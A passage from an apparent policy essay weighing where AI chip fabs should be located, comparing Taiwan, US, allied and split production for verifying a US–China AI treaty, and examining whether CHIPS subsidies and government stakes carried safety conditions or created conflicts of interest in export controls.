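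This argument is hard to reconcile with many governments subsidising their own fabs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) listed building fabs as a possible example of a domestic investment with serious risks. They also warned that countries could use their own chip production to escape controls that rely on the shared supply chain. New fabs that add to Taiwan's output, instead of replacing it, would also give developers more chips and probably speed up AI development.

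The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips for a similar reason. It presumes approval for chip sales between members, but its executive council must agree by consensus before a member can receive chipmaking machines. Chips last a few years, while a fab can keep making them after its host country has left the treaty. If China had a seat on the council, it could block shipments of new machines to Arizona.

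But the number of fabs is probably not the main difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Most of TSMC's planned new plants are in Taiwan, so the extra work for inspectors would come mainly from the boom in demand for chips.

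Enforcement depends more on how many independent companies and governments inspectors have to deal with. TSMC's fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden belong to the same company or its joint ventures, and their most important machines come from the same few suppliers. Rapidus in Japan would be a new company, but it would still depend on imported machines and on a government friendly to the United States. SMIC answers to the Chinese government and is trying to replace its foreign machines. Barnett's argument is therefore strong against helping China build fabs but much weaker against building them in Arizona.

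Ansari thinks governments could lose much of their leverage over manufacturing by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These rough dates are based on the threats from distributed training and new fabs in countries under export controls, not on American onshoring.

Dependence on Taiwan is itself dangerous. Barnett writes that a direct conflict between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI and increase the pressure to build more powerful systems. Barnett does not connect this to Taiwan's fabs, but if the fabs made either side more willing to fight over the island, concentrating production there could destroy the agreement it was supposed to help.

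Moving fabs out of Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war, but it is much less clear that it would make war less likely, because Beijing's claim to Taiwan doesn't depend on the fabs.

A reasonable compromise is to limit production to a few companies but spread their fabs across several countries. This would keep most of the benefit Barnett wants and reduce the dependence on Taiwan. It would also meet Barnett's minimum condition, as long as the host governments accepted inspections. The United States might find inspections hard to accept, since Chinese officials would presumably want to see the fabs in Arizona as well.

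### Four ways to arrange chip production

The table compares four arrangements from the point of view of a government that wants to enforce AI safeguards. (E) marks judgements based mainly on evidence, and (I) marks those based mainly on inference.

| Where production is | Tracking new chips | Power to cut off a violator | Resilience | Prospects of a verified US–China agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
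| Mainly Taiwan | Good, with few sites and one main company (E) | Strong for the US while TSMC needs American technology (E) | Poor, since a blockade would stop most supply (E) | Fair, but a war would end them (I) |
| Mainly the United States | Good, with direct access for US inspectors (I) | Strongest for the US, but weak against an American violator (I) | Good if Taiwan is cut off, but still reliant on one country (I) | Fair, if China can inspect American fabs (I) |
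| Spread among allies | Fairly good if the same few companies run the fabs (I) | Strong if the allies agree (I) | Best, except in a war across East Asia (I) | Fair to poor, because more governments must consent (I) |
| Split between US-aligned and Chinese supply | Good at home, poor across the divide (E) | Weak against a developer with its own country's chips (E) | Each side could survive losing the other's chips (I) | Probably poorest (I) |

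Today's world is closest to the first row, with some of the fourth because of Huawei. Researchers already struggle to measure Chinese compute from outside. For example, estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre have a wide error range.

No government has tried to negotiate an agreement like the one in the last column, so those ratings are the least certain. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement. One complication is that Taiwan would have to take part, but Beijing doesn't recognise it as a country. This may be solvable, because the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that avoids the question of its status. Making the chips in the United States would also avoid that question.

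American production would create a different problem for China. The draft treaty allows limits on annual chip production so that no member can quickly build up enough chips to break out of the agreement, and China would see a large American chip industry as a means of doing so. New chips are only part of the risk, though, because American companies already own most of the world's AI compute and the United States could break an agreement with what it has.

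A split supply is probably the worst arrangement for verification, because neither side could punish cheating by withholding chips. China would also have less to gain from joining, since the draft treaty rewards members with access to chips, and a country that makes its own needs that reward less. Separate supply chains would make an agreement harder but wouldn't rule it out. The United States and the Soviet Union each built their own nuclear weapons and still accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties.

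### Did public money buy any safeguards?

None of the main CHIPS awards or government shareholdings is known to carry a condition on AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce said it would track TSMC's progress through financial and programme reports, but its announcement describes AI as a market for the chips and lists no safety condition. The final contract is a separate document that could include one, but officials would have had every reason to advertise it. The government's Intel shares are also a poor tool for imposing safeguards because they come with no board seat.

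A foundry shouldn't be responsible for testing AI models, because it doesn't train them. But the government could have asked TSMC and Intel to record every AI die, check who designed it and report the totals, which would have been a small request next to billions of dollars in grants. The tax credit is a better opportunity now, because Congress has to pass a law to extend it and could make record-keeping a condition of the extension.

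Owning part of a chipmaker might also make a government less willing to restrict chip sales. The US government now gains from Intel's success and from the tariff on H200s bound for China. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, so this conflict of interest isn't unique to onshoring.

The American record is mixed. Officials approved large sales of AI chips to China while the government stood to collect a quarter of their value. But in November 2026 they restricted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose this cost Nvidia $44 billion a year in revenue, the low end of the Jefferies estimate. If half of that were profit taxed at 15% (illustrative figures), the government would lose $3.3 billion a year, more than the roughly $2.4 billion the tariff on H200s would bring in if every quarter matched the highest one known.

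So a financial interest did not stop the government from imposing a costly restriction, but it may have affected which sales officials allowed. The H200 sales produced tariff revenue, while chips sent straight to data centres in other countries did not. But the rented chips were often Blackwells, which are much faster than H200s, so there was also a good security reason to treat them differently. Two decisions are too few to show whether revenue or security explains the difference.

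The conflict is likely to be strongest when chips are plentiful. During a shortage, if one customer is refused chips, Nvidia can sell many of them to another, so it loses less. In a glut, every lost customer could leave a subsidised fab with more idle capacity and raise the cost of its wafers. A government that had promised voters jobs at that fab would find it hard to turn buyers away.

The US government makes this worse by having one department both promote and regulate the chip industry. The Commerce Department awards CHIPS grants, negotiated the Intel stake, recommends chip tariffs and licenses chip exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could separate the two jobs for chips as well, by moving export licences and any future chip registry to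 an agency that doesn't promote domestic chipmaking.
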